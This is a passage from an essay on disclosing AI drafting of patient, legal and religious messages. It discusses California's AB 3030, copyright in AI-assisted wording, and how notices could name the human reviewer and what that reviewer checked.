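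AB 3030, in force since 2025, covers AI-generated messages from hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices about a patient's health, but not about appointments or bills. If nobody qualified reviews an email, it must begin with a notice that AI generated it and tell the patient how to contact a human. In a chat, the notice must stay visible throughout.

The law doesn't define "reviewed", so a nurse who opens the patient's record and one who reads the draft in 15 seconds can both remove the notice, although only the first has made the judgement. The physicians in Biro's simulation, who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, would also have satisfied the rule. The law therefore gives a hospital a reason to have someone read each message, but no reason to give that person enough time. The patient also loses a warning that might have made him more careful.

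Copyright depends on who wrote the text, regardless of who made the judgement it expresses. The Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over the output to make her its author, even if she runs the same prompt many times and picks the best result. A doctor who thinks for an hour about an AI draft and approves it unchanged has no copyright in the wording. An assistant who rewrites the same advice in a livelier style may have copyright in the new wording, even if he never considered whether the advice is right. A tutor who only deletes an emoji from a draft has contributed too little to hold any copyright in it.

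This is sensible for copyright, which exists to reward original expression, but it would be a poor way to decide who made a medical or legal decision. An organization that wants to show that its staff make the judgements shouldn't count how many words they changed, because that measures their contribution to the wording rather than to the judgement.

### Whether to tell readers about AI drafting

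Under both the European and the Californian rule, a reader may never learn that a model wrote a text if a person reviewed it. The case for telling readers is strongest when they can act on the information. A patient who knows that a model drafted the reply may check whether it takes his stroke into account. A party to an arbitration who is told before the award can object while the arbitrator can still change her methods, whereas LaPaglia could only look for clues afterwards. The AAA-ICDR's general guidance of March 2025 asks arbitrators to disclose their use of generative AI if it materially affects the process or the reasoning, according to Mondaq.

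Readers may also feel deceived if they later learn that the text was AI-generated. A patient who thanked his doctor for a kind message about a frightening diagnosis might mind that a model wrote it, even if every fact in it was right. The exact words in the survivors' recordings matter so much that secretly generating any of them would be fraud.

There are good arguments against disclosing AI use. In a 2025 survey experiment at Duke University, Cavalier and colleagues found that people slightly preferred AI-written replies to patients' questions but were slightly less satisfied when they knew AI had written them. Disclosure can therefore make a good message seem worse. If every message carries a notice, patients will also soon scroll past it. And it is hard to decide what should require a notice, since every text would need one if spelling correction counted and, as Judge Neals points out,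 ordinary legal research tools now have AI built in.

A notice can also mislead. Many people take "This message was generated with AI" to mean that nobody has considered their case, which is unfair to a nurse who spent ten minutes on it. They are equally misled by "A clinician reviewed this message" if the clinician only skimmed it. An organization may also use a warning about possible errors to shift the checking onto the reader, who is usually the person least able to do it.

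Most of these problems come from notices that mention only the tool. Al-Sharif gives better advice, which is that the mufti should tell the questioner that the fatwa is the product of human reasoning and that AI was merely a tool. A hospital could write: "An AI system drafted this reply. Nurse Patel checked it against your medication list and your last three readings." This tells the patient who made the judgement and what she looked at. If he has had a stroke that the medication list doesn't mention, he can see that she may not know about it. The hospital could send this notice only when it was true, so the software would have to record which parts of the file she had opened.

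People should know when a model has proposed the outcome of a decision about their treatment, money or marriage, because they may want to ask the signatory whether the conclusion would have been the same without the model's draft. Messages such as a reply about opening hours don't need this disclosure.
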